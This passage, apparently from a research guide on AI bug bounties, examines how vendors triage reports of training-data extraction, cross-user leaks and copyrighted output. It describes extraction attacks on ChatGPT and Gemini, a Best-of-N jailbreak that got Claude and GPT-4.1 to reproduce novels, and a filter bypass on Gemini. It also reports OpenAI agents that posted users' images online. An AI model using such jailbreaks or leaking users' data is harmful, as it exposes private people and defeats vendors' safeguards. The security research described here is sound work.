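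Both results undervalue the method, which worked well enough that OpenAI changed its service in response. A researcher who used the same attack on a model trained on private email could earn thousands of dollars without needing any more skill. If vendors rate only the extracted text, researchers also have a reason to keep extracting until they find something confidential, which exposes more people. A vendor could avoid this by checking the training data itself and rating the method by the most sensitive data the method could plausibly extract.

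## Is the text training data, an invention or another user's data?

If a chatbot prints a stranger's name and phone number, the model may have memorized them or made them up, or a fault in the service may have shown the user part of someone else's conversation. All three can look the same, but bounty programs treat them very differently. An outsider can collect some evidence, but in most disputes only the vendor can determine where the text came from.

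### Why triage depends on origin

Suppose ChatGPT shows Marta Quillfeather's signature to a stranger. If she pasted it into her own chat that morning and a fault delivered it to the wrong person, other people's chats may be leaking too, and engineers need to find the fault quickly. If the model memorized the signature from the mailing-list archive, OpenAI has to filter the output or retrain the model instead. If the model invented both the name and the number, nobody's information has leaked.

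Microsoft rates input extraction, which recovers text another user entered while using the model, separately from training data reconstruction. It rates both as Important if the data is confidential. If the data is classified as General, it rates input extraction as Low, one level below reconstruction. It can rate a missing access check higher than either.

OpenAI also sorts reports by cause. Its safety program's rules send reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions to the security program. Its policy on public reference numbers for software flaws excludes hallucinations. A reviewer who decides that an apparently leaked record is a hallucination has therefore also decided that it isn't a security matter.

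A chatbot can also copy text from a web search, an uploaded file or its saved notes about the user. A researcher can rule out most of these by turning off search and memory and starting a new conversation.

| Evidence | What it can show | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the web or in a public dataset | The text is real and public, and the model probably memorized it if the match is long | Yes, but not for private text |
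| The same text in separate sessions | The output doesn't depend on a one-time fault | Yes, if the prompt still works |
| A random string planted in advance | The model or the service had the researcher's own data | Yes, but not for text already found |
| A search of the training data | Whether the text was in it | Only if the training data is public |
| The service's logs | What the model received, and whether the output matches another user's data | No |

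### Matching the text

A long exact match is the best evidence of memorization that an outsider can normally get. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, estimate the chance that such a match is a coincidence. If a researcher tries a set of prompts *P*, and *U* is the set of plausible outputs, all about equally likely, then the false positive rate (FPR) is roughly

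$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

A model given the first three digits of a seven-digit phone number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the other four on a single prompt. If the researcher tries 1,000 prompts and reports only the one that worked, the chance of a lucky hit rises to about 1 in 10. A matching 50-token passage is much stronger evidence of memorization. Even with just two plausible choices for each token, there are about a quadrillion possible passages, so the chance of a coincidental match after 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion.

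Real text is often more predictable than that. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the passages.

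Many of the deleted passages still had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. When the team also deleted partial matches, the completion rate fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found many software licenses and other boilerplate among the memorized passages. Unusual text is therefore better evidence than a page of standard code.

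A match on the web, like those in the 2023 ChatGPT study, also shows that the text is public, which can rule out a reward. Text may be real even if a search finds no match, since private documents and deleted pages won't turn up.

### Why membership inference is weaker evidence

If the output is too short to match, a researcher could try membership inference, for example by showing that the model finds a record unusually predictable. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this can't prove that a commercial model trained on the record. To know whether the result is unusual, the researcher would need to compare it with the same model trained without that record. Outsiders don't have the training data, and retraining a large model would cost far too much.

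Some researchers instead compare the record with text written after the model's training ended. But newer text mentions newer events and dates, which alone may make it harder for the model to predict.

Comparing a published text with an unpublished alternative has a different problem, which is that a model can learn details of the published text from other sources. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, news stories and fan pages all use the name.

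This objection matters less for personal information than for copyright. A novelist needs to show that a company copied the book itself, but Quillfeather's number is exposed whether the model learned it from the archive or from a page that quoted the archive. The source could affect whether a bug bounty program considers the number public, though.

### Repeating the result

Getting the same text in several new sessions, preferably from different accounts, makes a one-time fault unlikely. It doesn't show that the text is genuine, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that their starting model predicted New York City and Los Angeles for nearly every prompt about where someone lived, and they excluded both cities from their results.

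They also compared how likely the model finds a detail when the prompt names the person with how likely it finds the same detail under a generic prompt:

$$s(C) = \log P(C \mid \text{prompt with the name}) - \log P(C \mid \text{generic prompt})$$

If the model gives New York City a probability of 10% with or without the person's name, the score is 0. If it gives Duluth 2% with the name and 0.01% without it, the name makes Duluth 200 times as likely, and the score is about 5.3. This suggests that the model associates the person with Duluth.

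The calculation requires token probabilities, which ordinary chat windows don't show. A rougher check is to ask the same question about several invented people. If the model gives them the same address, the original answer was probably a guess.

If the researcher can't repeat the result, that is weak evidence that nothing leaked. A fault that mixes up two users' data may depend on both using the service at the same moment, which the researcher can't recreate.

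### Planting a marker

A *canary* is a random string that someone plants in a document to check later whether a model trained on it. In one example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that never saw the article has no reason to prefer the right number over the other 999,999,999. If *X* is the set of possible numbers and the right one is among the *k* that the model finds most likely, then

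$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

The number would rank among the top ten by chance at most once in 100 million tries. This bound holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and the choice didn't affect anything else in the training data. Hiding the string in the page's code therefore helps, because web crawlers will find it there but readers won't copy it.

Companies can easily filter out random strings. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five kinds of canary and reports that detection still works after someone paraphrases the whole document. Detection scored above 0.86 in that test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating models that trained on the document from models that didn't. A score at that level would be good reason for suspicion, but not enough to accuse a particular model of training on the document.

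A bounty researcher could plant a random string in their own chats and look for it from a second account. If it appeared there the same afternoon, the service would almost certainly have leaked it between accounts, since the vendor would hardly have had time to train and release a new model. If it first appeared months later with a new model, memorization would be the likelier explanation. The test exposes only the researcher's own data and shows that the text wasn't public.

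The main difficulty is that models rarely memorize text that appears only once or twice in their training data. A researcher might plant the string, wait a year and find nothing, even though the company trained on the chat.

### What the vendor can check

Even if the prompt doesn't produce the text again, the vendor can search the training data for it. The vendor can also look up the original request in its logs to see what the model received, which files the service retrieved and whether the output matches another user's data.

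The vendor therefore holds the evidence that would settle a dispute over its own mistake, and the researcher usually has to accept a short summary. Researchers can make the vendor's search easier by recording the time, the account, the conversation ID and the exact output.

### Answers to an empty query

In May 2025 a researcher sent OpenAI an encrypted report saying that its service was showing them answers meant for other users. They had been using a speech-to-text model with recordings close to its 1,500-second limit. They received fluent answers in several languages to questions they hadn't asked, rather than a transcript.

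One answer was a financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan. The researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report without web search, and it replied that it had no such figures in its training data. The researcher concluded that the report came from another user's session, in which the model could search the web. But a model's statements about its training data aren't reliable, as ChatGPT's apology over the memorized BBC passage showed in 2023.

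The researcher went public on July 15, after nearly seven weeks without a personal reply. The next day, OpenAI's security team explained that a bug discarded the whole input when a recording produced too many tokens, so the model received an empty query. The model then picked a first token at random and kept adding likely tokens until it had a complete answer. OpenAI denied that the output contained other users' data and didn't consider the bug a security vulnerability.

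The researcher then checked the financial report more closely. Most of the figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and they didn't match public filings or press reports. The researcher accepted OpenAI's explanation and apologized. A check in May against those filings might have prevented the mistake.

The output looked like other people's chats because chat models learn from conversations. *Magpie* (2024) describes how to produce such text deliberately. The model receives only the opening of the template that normally surrounds a user's message, and it writes a plausible question of its own.

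Some of this text is close to real training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* used the same kind of prompt on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and compared the output with the examples its developers used to turn it into an assistant. One output reproduced a math question from those examples, with the same worked solution and correct answer but different wrong options. The two versions had a similarity of 0.70 when compared character by character, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorization, and 0.99 when compared by meaning.

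OpenAI's explanation rules out a cross-user leak, but it doesn't rule out memorized text in other answers to empty queries. The method used on OLMo 2 needs control over the template. Closed chatbots don't normally allow this, but a bug that discards the user's message may have a similar effect. Invention is the best explanation for the Kazakh report because the figures are wrong. Comparing text by meaning is of little use for personal details, since a phone number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

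### Gemini and 1.5 million letters

*Training Data Vomit*, an article that an independent researcher published on June 5, 2026, describes an attack on Gemini inside Google Search. The researcher asked Gemini to run a program that would print the letter A 1.5 million times, and then to tell ten jokes. Gemini instead printed website code, machine learning datasets and a personal blog post by someone in the UK who struggled to manage daily tasks. According to the researcher, the output also included real users' names, email addresses and logs. A request for 10 million letters didn't have this effect.

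The researcher says that Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior" because it described no clear attack scenario, and that Google did the same with more than ten related reports.

The behavior resembles the divergence attack on ChatGPT, so memorization is a reasonable suspicion. But the article doesn't match any of the output to a web page or dataset. People use chatbots every day to write working code and coherent personal stories, so the article is wrong to argue that models don't invent them. The code it shows is a button for a billing page, a common web element that a model could easily write from scratch.

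The researcher repeated the attack in dozens of sessions and published 20 redacted screenshots. This is good evidence that the prompt made Gemini misbehave. To show memorization, the researcher would also need to find the same unusual text outside Gemini. Searching the web for one sentence of the blog post would have been an easy start. But because the attack ran inside Google Search, a match could also mean that Gemini had just retrieved the page rather than memorized it.

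The personal details could have been much stronger evidence. The researcher had good reason to hide them from readers, but could still have reported how many belonged to real people and how they had checked. The article includes neither. It also describes the output as both proprietary data and public web scrapes, which Google's published rules treated very differently.

The researcher also argues that Google later changed Gemini so that the prompt stopped working, and that "the patch defines the bug." The article's timeline is unclear. It puts the change more than a month before publication, but many of its screenshots are dated June 3 or 4. The researcher may have captured old conversations on those days, but the article doesn't explain the dates. It also describes both an immediate fix after the report and a gradual improvement.

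Even if Google changed Gemini because of the report, that wouldn't show that private data had leaked. Google could have wanted to stop people from wasting computing power, which the researcher's report title called "resource exhaustion", or to stop Gemini from printing nonsense. OpenAI fixed the empty-query bug while denying that it had leaked anything, and the researcher in that case later agreed.

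A patch is good evidence that the vendor preferred the new behavior, so "Intended Behavior" is an unhelpful label for an answer that gave a stranger's diary instead of ten jokes. Google could have called it a fault that didn't qualify for a reward. The article doesn't establish or rule out a leak of training data, but Google could find out by searching its data for the blog post.

### The ChatGPT report that OpenAI reopened

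Bugcrowd published another disputed case in August 2026. In Uzonyi (2026), *URGENT*, the researcher Adam Uzonyi describes how, during normal use, ChatGPT showed him detailed health information that hadn't come from his account or files.

The first reviewer closed Uzonyi's report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. A follow-up was marked as a duplicate, so he filed a third report with "URGENT" in the title. Bugcrowd and OpenAI then reopened the case. They told him that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions." OpenAI rated the issue P1 (critical), paid him $2,000 and marked it as resolved.

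The published document contains two incompatible accounts of what Uzonyi saw. In the abstract, he claims that OpenAI confirmed the text was authentic data from a different user, including health information. A later statement says that OpenAI "did not confirm the observed content was authentic information belonging to another user". OpenAI also didn't confirm that the text contained personal or health information. It acknowledged only that the output *appeared* to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation.

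The evidence supports OpenAI's narrower statement. Uzonyi writes elsewhere in the document that a check against real records is "an unconfirmed inference". He had no access to OpenAI's logs, and he didn't run controlled tests.

He suggests two possible causes. Chatbot services save some of the work they do on one prompt to reuse on another, and a mix-up there could add one user's text to someone else's request. Alternatively, the system that searches uploaded files may have failed to restrict the search to Uzonyi's own files. He points out that the output looked like structured data from a file, which would fit the second explanation. OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

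The rating still makes a simple hallucination less likely. OpenAI had refused in 2025 to treat the empty-query bug as a vulnerability, so it would be odd for it to rate a similar bug as critical a year later. The payment shows that OpenAI accepted a serious flaw, but it could have found a real weakness in how it separated users' data without establishing that the weakness produced this particular output. We therefore can't tell from the payment whether a real patient's records leaked.

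Uzonyi recommends that vendors check such reports against real records before closing them, and give them to a reviewer who has access to the logs. This is good advice, because failing to reproduce a rare fault is weak evidence about what happened the first time. He also wants reviewers to treat detailed, consistent personal data as a reason to check. That makes sense as long as nobody treats the detail as proof, since the Kazakh financial report was also detailed.

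Uzonyi's reports may have made triage harder. One used the label "prompt injection", which usually means hidden instructions that hijack a model. He now says no injection was involved and that the label came from the reporting process. A reviewer who looked for an attack in the prompt would have found none.

### When nobody doubts the origin

A missing permission check is much easier to prove. In *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, Sandeep (2025) describes a Meta AI flaw that he reported on December 26, 2024. He asked the chatbot for an image, clicked "Edit" and intercepted the request that his browser sent to Meta. The request contained the image's ID number. When he replaced it with the number of another user's image, Meta's server returned that image and the prompt used to create it.

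The numbers were easy to guess, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts*. Meta paid $10,000, deployed a temporary fix on January 24, 2025, and completed the full fix by April 24. It found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

The leak was an ordinary access control failure, although a language model had written or drawn some of the exposed material. A researcher can prove this kind of flaw by creating a prompt in one of their own accounts and retrieving it from another. The prompt comes back word for word every time, which shows that the model didn't make it up.

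Researchers at Parameter Labs used only their own test accounts to demonstrate a flaw in ChatGPT's website in October 2026. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that an attacker could share a chat containing hidden code that would steal the private messages of anyone who opened the link while logged in. OpenAI received the report on October 18, confirmed it three days later and fixed the flaw by October 26. It rated the flaw critical and paid $5,000.

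Uzonyi's report received the same rating less directly and earned less than half as much. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. One likely reason is that the Parameter Labs team could show exactly how the attack worked and what it exposed.

### When user data becomes training data

The categories overlap if a company trains a model on its users' conversations. Suppose Quillfeather asks a chatbot to draft an email containing her phone number, the company adds the chat to its training data, and the next model prints the number to a stranger. The number is both memorized training data and another user's data, even though every permission check worked.

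This can happen with major chatbots. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all train on conversations from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless the user switched off a setting. OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business and API customers by default. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites 2024 reports that xAI's Grok trained on user data by default, and that X suspended training on personal data under pressure from Ireland's data protection regulator. Companies change these settings often, so a researcher needs to know which setting applied when the conversation took place.

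Furukawa and Oprea tested how much a model reveals after this kind of training. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and added follow-up messages in which invented users asked for help with tasks such as writing emails to their doctors. The birth dates, addresses and other details in the conversations were made up, so the original model couldn't have memorized them. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations.

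They tried to recover the medical users' details from their names alone. The correct email address was among the model's 50 best candidates in 15.9% of attempts, and the correct city in 15.7%. With only five candidates, the rates fell to 4.6% and 2.5%. Birth dates were almost impossible to recover. As in the Enron tests, some of the correct email addresses may have been guesses. An attacker would also have to work out which of the 50 candidates was right, so the attack would probably not meet Microsoft's accuracy requirement.

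The results also depend on where the details appeared. In this type of fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the assistant's replies and uses the user's messages only as context, so the researchers made sure that the personal details appeared in the replies. The model is more likely to memorize Quillfeather's number if the chatbot puts it at the bottom of her email than if only she types it, because training then teaches the model to print it.

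Customer service bots carry a similar risk. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied bots that turn a conversation into a short structured record, such as a restaurant booking with a time, a name and a phone number. The bots learned to write these records from customers' conversations, so an attacker could try to extract the records even though the bots never learned to repeat the customers' words.

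The researchers ranked the extracted records by how likely they were to be genuine, then checked the top 100 against the training data. When they had no information about a booking, at best 67% of the individual values and 26% of the complete records were genuine. When they supplied part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for individual values and more than 70% for complete records. These figures don't measure how many customers were exposed, and a genuine value could be as harmless as "Italian food". The attack used token probabilities, which many services hide. A complete booking with a name and phone number would still be a serious finding, because it wouldn't be on any public web page.

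Bounty rules are unclear about where such a finding belongs. Microsoft's ratings for training data reconstruction and input extraction both seem to fit, and for confidential data they lead to the same result. OpenAI's rules are harder to apply. A stranger has no permission to read Quillfeather's chats, which suggests the finding belongs in the security program, but that program's exclusion of model responses could still apply. The best argument for a reward is that the text was private and the vendor was responsible for protecting it.

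User data can also leak from a training dataset without any memorization. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken images belonging to ChatGPT users and posted them on image-hosting sites. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently got the images from the company's stored training data. OpenAI said the links weren't publicly listed and the hosting companies had removed most of the images. Because the agents copied the files directly, this was an ordinary data leak, and nobody needed to test whether a model had invented the images.

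The images came from users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). They had also passed through a filter meant to unlink each image from its owner. Such a filter protects people if the dataset leaks, but it can make a later report harder to resolve. If a model prints part of a private conversation, the company may find the text in its training data but not know whose it was.

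## Why is reproducing copyrighted text not rewarded?

Google doesn't pay for reports that its AI products have reproduced copyrighted text, and 0DIN doesn't pay for such reports on certain models. Google's October 2023 criteria exclude findings of "content appearing to be copyright-protected" and point to a separate reporting channel for them. Because the text only has to appear protected, a reviewer can close a report without working out whether anyone owns the text. Google kept this wording in the March 2025 version of its abuse rules.

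In October 2025 Google moved AI issues to its new AI program, which seems to have kept the exclusion. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists copyright infringement among the content issues Google wants people to report through feedback channels. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a bounty program isn't the right place for such issues.

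In the June 2026 version of its scope page, 0DIN excludes copyright violations for Amazon's Nova, IBM's Granite, NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron, and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.2. The exclusion applies to what 0DIN calls *guardrail jailbreaks*, which earn $500 to $1,000. The page doesn't list this exclusion for the other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most of the Claude models, it excludes jailbreaks about illicit substances but doesn't mention copyright. A researcher could reasonably conclude that a jailbreak that makes GPT-5.5 print a novel is eligible, but 0DIN doesn't say so, and it would be wise to ask before doing the work.

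### The reasons for excluding it

Anyone can buy or borrow a published book, so a model that prints one hasn't revealed anything confidential. That is a good reason to refuse a security reward, but it doesn't explain why Google needs a rule about copyright. Google's criteria already exclude public information, so the copyright rule can change the outcome only when the text is not public.

Vendors can also make the weaker argument that the injured party is the rights holder, who may never have used the product. Marta Quillfeather may never have used Gemini either, yet Google's 2023 criteria would have covered sensitive, non-public information about her. Google also accepts reports of model theft and explains that its models often include "sensitive intellectual property", so it will pay to protect intellectual property that it owns.

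A better version of the argument is that a novelist can ask a court to stop the copying and award damages, whereas a bounty would pay only the finder.

It is also hard to decide whether an output infringes copyright. That depends on who owns the text, how much of it the model copied and which exceptions apply, and a triage analyst can't settle any of those questions. The analyst may not need to, though. Reviewers already judge whether data is sensitive without ruling on privacy law, and they could likewise check that a model printed 5,000 words of a novel, or that a filter failed to stop it. A vendor might also fear that paying for such a report would help a rights holder sue it. This concern isn't in Google's criteria, but it would be understandable for a company with copyright cases in progress.

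### Whole novels from commercial models

The strongest evidence that commercial models can reproduce books comes from *Extracting books from production language models*, which researchers at Stanford and Yale published in January 2026. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They mostly chose books that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results are weak evidence of how much of an average book a model can reproduce.

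The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini and Grok did so. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the instruction's spelling, capital letters and word order until one version works. They went on only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the passage they expected. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book.

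Long outputs rarely match a book perfectly, so the team needed a measure that tolerated small differences without counting coincidences. Its software found every stretch of text that matched the book, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and threw away any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| is the length of the book in words, the share recovered is

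$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

The software counted only passages that appeared in the same order as in the book, so it can miss some copied text. The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the "continue" requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
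| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking. GPT-4.1's score of 4.0%, about 3,200 words of the book, is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

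Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and of two older public-domain novels, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the team tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and none of them could continue it.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper, Percy Liang and other researchers extracted entire books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, starting from a short prompt. Because they ran the model themselves, they could use beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It produced the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and gave the same result every time. Customers of a commercial service don't have that control, and they also face refusals and filters, so it was unclear before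 the later study whether books could be extracted from commercial services too.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic had stopped offering the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat interface, although the researchers don't say that their report was the reason. On December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers don't mention a bounty in their account of the disclosure.

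The cost of extracting a book supports vendors who see little practical danger in it. A paperback costs much less than $120, and the 2025 work on Llama had already acknowledged that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." Extraction from Gemini cost only $2.44, but it produced about three quarters of a novel, with gaps.

The case for a reward is stronger if the report is about the safeguards rather than the book. In early tests, Gemini sometimes stopped returning text and linked to documentation about its filter for copyrighted material. The researchers reduced this by changing a setting and adding a short instruction. That is a specific gap in a filter, like the one the Dropbox engineers reported to OpenAI. Under Google's rules, the report would still go to the copyright channel.

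Under 0DIN's jailbreak category, a researcher can have less to report when a model has weaker safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had a guardrail to bypass. Grok printed most of the book when asked, so it's hard to claim a reward for bypassing a guardrail.

### The dispute with The New York Times

In a public reply to the *New York Times* lawsuit in January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was trying to eliminate, so it can't easily argue that a model is working as intended when it reproduces a news article. Its bug bounty still excludes the content of model responses. This is consistent, because bounty programs pay for security flaws and most bugs aren't security flaws.

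OpenAI has since estimated how rare verbatim reproduction is. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates.

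OpenAI's figure doesn't contradict the study of novels, because it describes what people encounter in normal use of ChatGPT, while the Stanford and Yale team measured what someone can deliberately extract. Bounty programs normally judge reports by what an attacker could do, so a low rate in everyday use wouldn't be enough to dismiss one.

The court had not ruled on the publishers' motion by early November. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. Their motion covers only training, so a decision on it may do little to clarify the law on outputs. OpenAI also disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the publishers registered them properly. A bounty reviewer could face similar questions if copyright reports were in scope.

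### How courts have treated memorization

US courts have so far focused on training. In June 2025, two federal judges, in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. *Extracting books from production language models* points out that both judges noted the plaintiffs' lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their work. Extraction research could supply that evidence in later cases.

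On November 11, 2025, a German court went further and largely ruled in favor of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers. GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary, says GEMA claimed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions. The court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors by attributing altered lyrics to them.

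The court treated both the memorized lyrics inside the model and the lyrics in its output as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). European law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyze them. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling a training dataset, but not training the model. It reasoned that a model that memorizes a text takes over the whole text rather than only extracting information from it, according to quotations from the ruling in CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025).

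If that reasoning stands, an output filter wouldn't solve the vendor's legal problem, because the model would still contain a copy. The court also ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary. As of September 2026, an appeal was pending before Munich's higher regional court.

The court also held OpenAI, rather than the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and operated the models. OpenAI's complaint that *The New York Times* misused ChatGPT would have less force against a prompt that simply asks for a song. A jailbreak may weaken a copyright claim, because the user did more to cause the copying. In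 a bounty report, however, an ingenious and repeatable way around a safeguard is usually the best thing a researcher can offer, so the same experiment can make a good security report but weak evidence in court, or the reverse.

English law currently takes the opposite position. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over an image generator, and in 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy. Getty was due to take the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

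The Munich court then disagreed with the English one in a second GEMA case, against the AI music company Suno, in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court held that a model copies a song if people can extract the original from it. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The judges also heard about academic research on extracting training data.

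Suno lost on several other points. The court found that the company had copied songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. It applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and rejected the fair use defense in a 30-page discussion. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI before the European Union's highest court. A Hungarian publisher says that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them for users. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the judges but don't bind them, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained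 Gemini on these articles. In his view, training also falls outside the right the publisher relied on, which covers the "online use" of press articles.

Szpunar advised that Gemini can infringe that right in some circumstances when it retrieves a web article and reuses it in an answer. So for press publishers, at least, the legal position may depend on whether the text came from the model's weights or from a live web page, and users often can't tell which. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also discusses training, in case the court wants guidance. It concludes that training involves reproducing protected works, but cautions that some of these views are provisional.

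Vendors reasonably say that reviewers shouldn't decide infringement, since courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether a model contains copies. But the reports may still be useful to vendors. In Germany, at least, a report that a model can reproduce a song's lyrics may be an early warning of a lawsuit. A vendor could pay for such reports through a separate program run by its lawyers, though a rights holder might then ask a court to order the vendor to hand over the reports.

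### Text that is both copyrighted and private

Copyright automatically protects most original writing, including private emails, office memos and diaries. A reviewer who applied Google's copyright exclusion literally would therefore reject nearly all of the private writing that Google's rule on training data extraction accepts. For example, a long email in which Quillfeather tells a friend about an illness is sensitive and non-public, and she also owns the copyright to it.

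The exclusion is best read as applying to reports about copying, and the extraction rule to reports about disclosure. Google doesn't specify in its criteria which rule takes priority, so a researcher who has extracted a private document would do better to describe the breach of confidence and not mention copyright.

An unpublished manuscript and a paywalled article are harder cases because their owners care about both copying and access. The table shows how the rules apply to each if a researcher can prove that the model memorized the text.

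| Program | Unpublished manuscript | Paywalled article |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 criteria | Accepted if the reviewer considers it sensitive and puts disclosure before copyright | Probably excluded as copyrighted, and perhaps also as public |
| 0DIN, Grok 4 | Excluded as a jailbreak, but perhaps eligible as exfiltration of training data | Excluded as a jailbreak, with a weak claim as exfiltration |
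| 0DIN, GPT-5.5 | Perhaps eligible as either | Perhaps eligible as a jailbreak |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Up to $4,000 if it counts as customer data | Probably $0, as text meant for the public |
| OpenAI | Excluded from the security program without a further security impact, but the safety program might consider it | Probably excluded from both |
| Meta | Fits the invitation to report extracted training data | Fits the wording, but is hard to present as a privacy or security issue |

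The manuscript has the strongest case for a reward if it came from a user. Suppose a novelist uploads an unfinished book to a chatbot for comments, the company trains on the conversation, and the next model outputs a chapter to a stranger. None of the usual reasons for excluding copyrighted text works well here, because the chapter was secret, the injured party is a customer, and nobody has to rule on infringement to see that a private file has reached the wrong person. The novelist could also prove where the text came from by producing the original file, which a stranger couldn't do.

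However, such a leak is much less likely than the extraction of *Harry Potter*, because a private draft may appear only once in the training data. The books researchers have extracted in full are among the most widely copied novels in the world, so their text is not secret.

A paywall doesn't make an ordinary news article confidential, because the article is still meant for the public and anyone who pays can read it. Microsoft might rate the extraction of a subscriber-only report higher if readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement, since the company gives media files shared under such agreements as an example of non-public data.

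Finding a paywalled article in a model's output doesn't prove that the vendor got past the paywall. OpenAI says it didn't bypass paywalls to collect its training data, and a crawler could have found a copy of the article on another site.

If a chatbot gets past the paywall to fetch the article live, the problem looks more like a failure of access control. It could also breach the publisher's rights in the European Union, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), an account of Szpunar's opinion. But the paywall belongs to the newspaper, and Google's criteria would probably treat the output as a copyright issue. A researcher who found the gap might do better to report it to the newspaper, which can fix the paywall and may have its own bounty program.

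## What does privacy law say about the same output?

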